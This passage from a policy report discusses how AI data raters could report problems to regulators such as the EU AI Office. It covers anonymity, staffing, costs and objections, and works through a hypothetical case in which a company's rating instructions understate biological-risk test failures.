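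The AI Office offers no rewards for reporting. If it did, even a small share of a fine could change a rater's life. Ten per cent of a 15-million-euro fine is more than 60 years' pay for the median worker in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey. But the money would arrive years after the worker needed it, if at all. A fund that replaced a few months' lost wages would probably help more people decide to report.

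Only four of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity. All four got it, but two later lost it. Beri and Baker still recommend anonymous reporting, because famous cases are less likely to involve anonymous people. Other evidence supports them. Most of Psst's new clients want to stay anonymous, and 16 of the 22 AI and technology cases in AIWI's collection are anonymous reports. But neither AIWI's figures nor the 30 cases can show how common anonymity is. AIWI chose its cases from more than 70 and found the anonymous ones in press reports from a single year.

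The advice on staffing also draws on evidence from outside the 30 cases. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people. An earlier estimate put the team that sorts the tips at 30 to 50 people. At that size, each person would sort about 500 to 830 tips a year, or two to three every working day.

The study's main weakness here is that its sample may not represent data workers. The typical whistleblower in it was about 45, at least half had a postgraduate degree, and most were mid-level employees or executives at large organisations. A 24-year-old annotator paid by the task might respond quite differently to a reward or a promise of confidentiality. The study also includes only people whose reports succeeded, so it can't show what separates a successful report from a failed one.

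AIWI's collection has the same gap. The six whistleblowers it names, including Frances Haugen of Facebook and Timnit Gebru of Google, were all employees of large companies. AIWI found that every named case was followed by some change at the company, but a case with no result would have been less likely to become well known.

One of the anonymous cases involves annotation workers. AIWI writes that more than 30 current and former xAI workers reported that Grok had produced child sexual abuse material, and that xAI filed no reports in 2024 with the US centre that collects such reports. Business Insider, which broke the story, interviewed more than 30 workers, but only 12 described sexually explicit material. The claim is still serious with 12 witnesses, but AIWI's mistake shows why a reporting route should record what each person saw instead of a total.

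### One report from a rater to a regulator

Suppose an AI company has published a safety policy for a powerful model, under which any answer that gives useful help towards a biological weapon counts as a failure in the company's tests. A rater at a vendor in Poland receives an instruction to pass such answers if they include a safety warning.

The rater describes the rule to a lawyer without copying any test questions, and the lawyer says the EU Whistleblower Directive probably applies. A rater at another vendor, who doesn't know the first, has reported the same rule. The lawyer helps them send separate reports through the AI Office's whistleblower tool that include the project's nickname, the dates and the wording they remember.

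Under the AI Act, companies with the most advanced models have to test them and reduce serious risks, and the office can demand documents to check whether they have. It should ask for these records:

- Every dated version of the rating instructions for the biological tests.
- The model's answers and the raters' individual scores.
- The company's messages to its vendors about how to score warnings.
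- The results that the company reported to the office.

The request should cover all the biological tests from several months. If it quoted the disputed sentence, the company could work out which teams had received that sentence.

Suppose the records contain 2,000 test questions. The model refused 1,900, gave useful help with a warning 90 times, and gave useful help without a warning 10 times. The failure rate is 0.5 per cent under the raters' instruction, which counts only the 10 answers without a warning, and 5 per cent under the published policy, which counts all 100 answers that gave useful help.

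The office's finding then depends on how the company used the scores. If the company reported 0.5 per cent as the result under its published policy, the office could conclude that it had supplied misleading information and tested the model inadequately. The office could then require new tests and impose a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. If the company had corrected the scores and reported 5 per cent, its report would be accurate despite the odd instruction, though the office might still ask why it released a model that failed so often. If the instruction was part of an experiment that never affected the test results, there would be no violation, and the office could tell the raters so through the anonymous inbox.

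The same approach would work for other questions about how people carried out a task. A worker's report can show where to look for a problem, and company records can then show how widespread it was. Together, they can establish whether human reviewers had the time and training that a company claimed, whether private footage reached people who shouldn't have seen it, or whether a vendor ignored its client's rules.

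Such reports can't establish that a model is safe. In the example, the office would learn that the model sometimes gives useful help but would need specialists to judge how dangerous that help is. Reports also don't cover any step that companies have handed to AI graders, and a lack of reports may only mean that workers are afraid or have never heard of the route. To find out whether a rating rule changed a model's behaviour, a regulator would need to compare versions trained with and without it, but the company may never have trained both.

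### Costs and objections

The cost of a reporting route depends mostly on how many reports need more than a first reading. If one in a thousand of Outlier's 900,000 freelancers reported something each year, the AI Office's three intake staff would each get 300 reports from that platform alone, which they could read but not investigate. Worker associations and groups like Psst could reduce the load by sorting reports first, but they would need funding. Companies could provide it, under an arrangement they can't cancel after an embarrassing report.

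Some reports will be false, by mistake or out of spite. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how many lead to punishment, because a company that expects fines regardless of its conduct has less reason to obey the law. A set of instructions with a date on it can often settle a false claim quickly. The greater risk is that a regulator publicises an accusation before checking it, so the regulator should keep the company's name confidential until it has checked.

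Operators of a reporting route can limit the risk to trade secrets by asking workers for a description first and for a document only if a lawyer or regulator needs it. Regulators have duties of secrecy, and they can get the full text from the company anyway. Vendors already show the same instructions to hundreds or thousands of workers, so showing them to a few officials adds little risk. Users' conversations need stricter treatment, and operators should refuse copies of them unless a regulator has a secure way to receive them.

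Labour complaints would probably outnumber reports about models, since nearly every contractor has views on pay and few see a dangerous instruction. A single queue could leave an urgent safety report behind hundreds of disputes over unpaid hours. Sorting the reports would help, but a route that rejected labour complaints would lose important evidence. A report like the Appen rater's letter to Congress, which covered both time limits and Bard's answers, should go to a labour inspectorate as well as an AI regulator. Workers who get help with a wage claim may also be more willing to report other problems later.

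The most serious objection to a reporting route is that it can bury complaints. A company may welcome an internal hotline because it hears about problems before journalists do, then close each case without changing anything. A worker who has used the hotline may also be easier to identify if the story later appears in the press. The supply-chain directive partly addresses this by letting people go to an authority without complaining to the company first. Regulators can also delay, and outsiders cannot tell when the process is confidential. Without identifying anyone, regulators could publish how many reports they received from contractors, how many led to a request for records, how long each stage took and how many ended in a correction.
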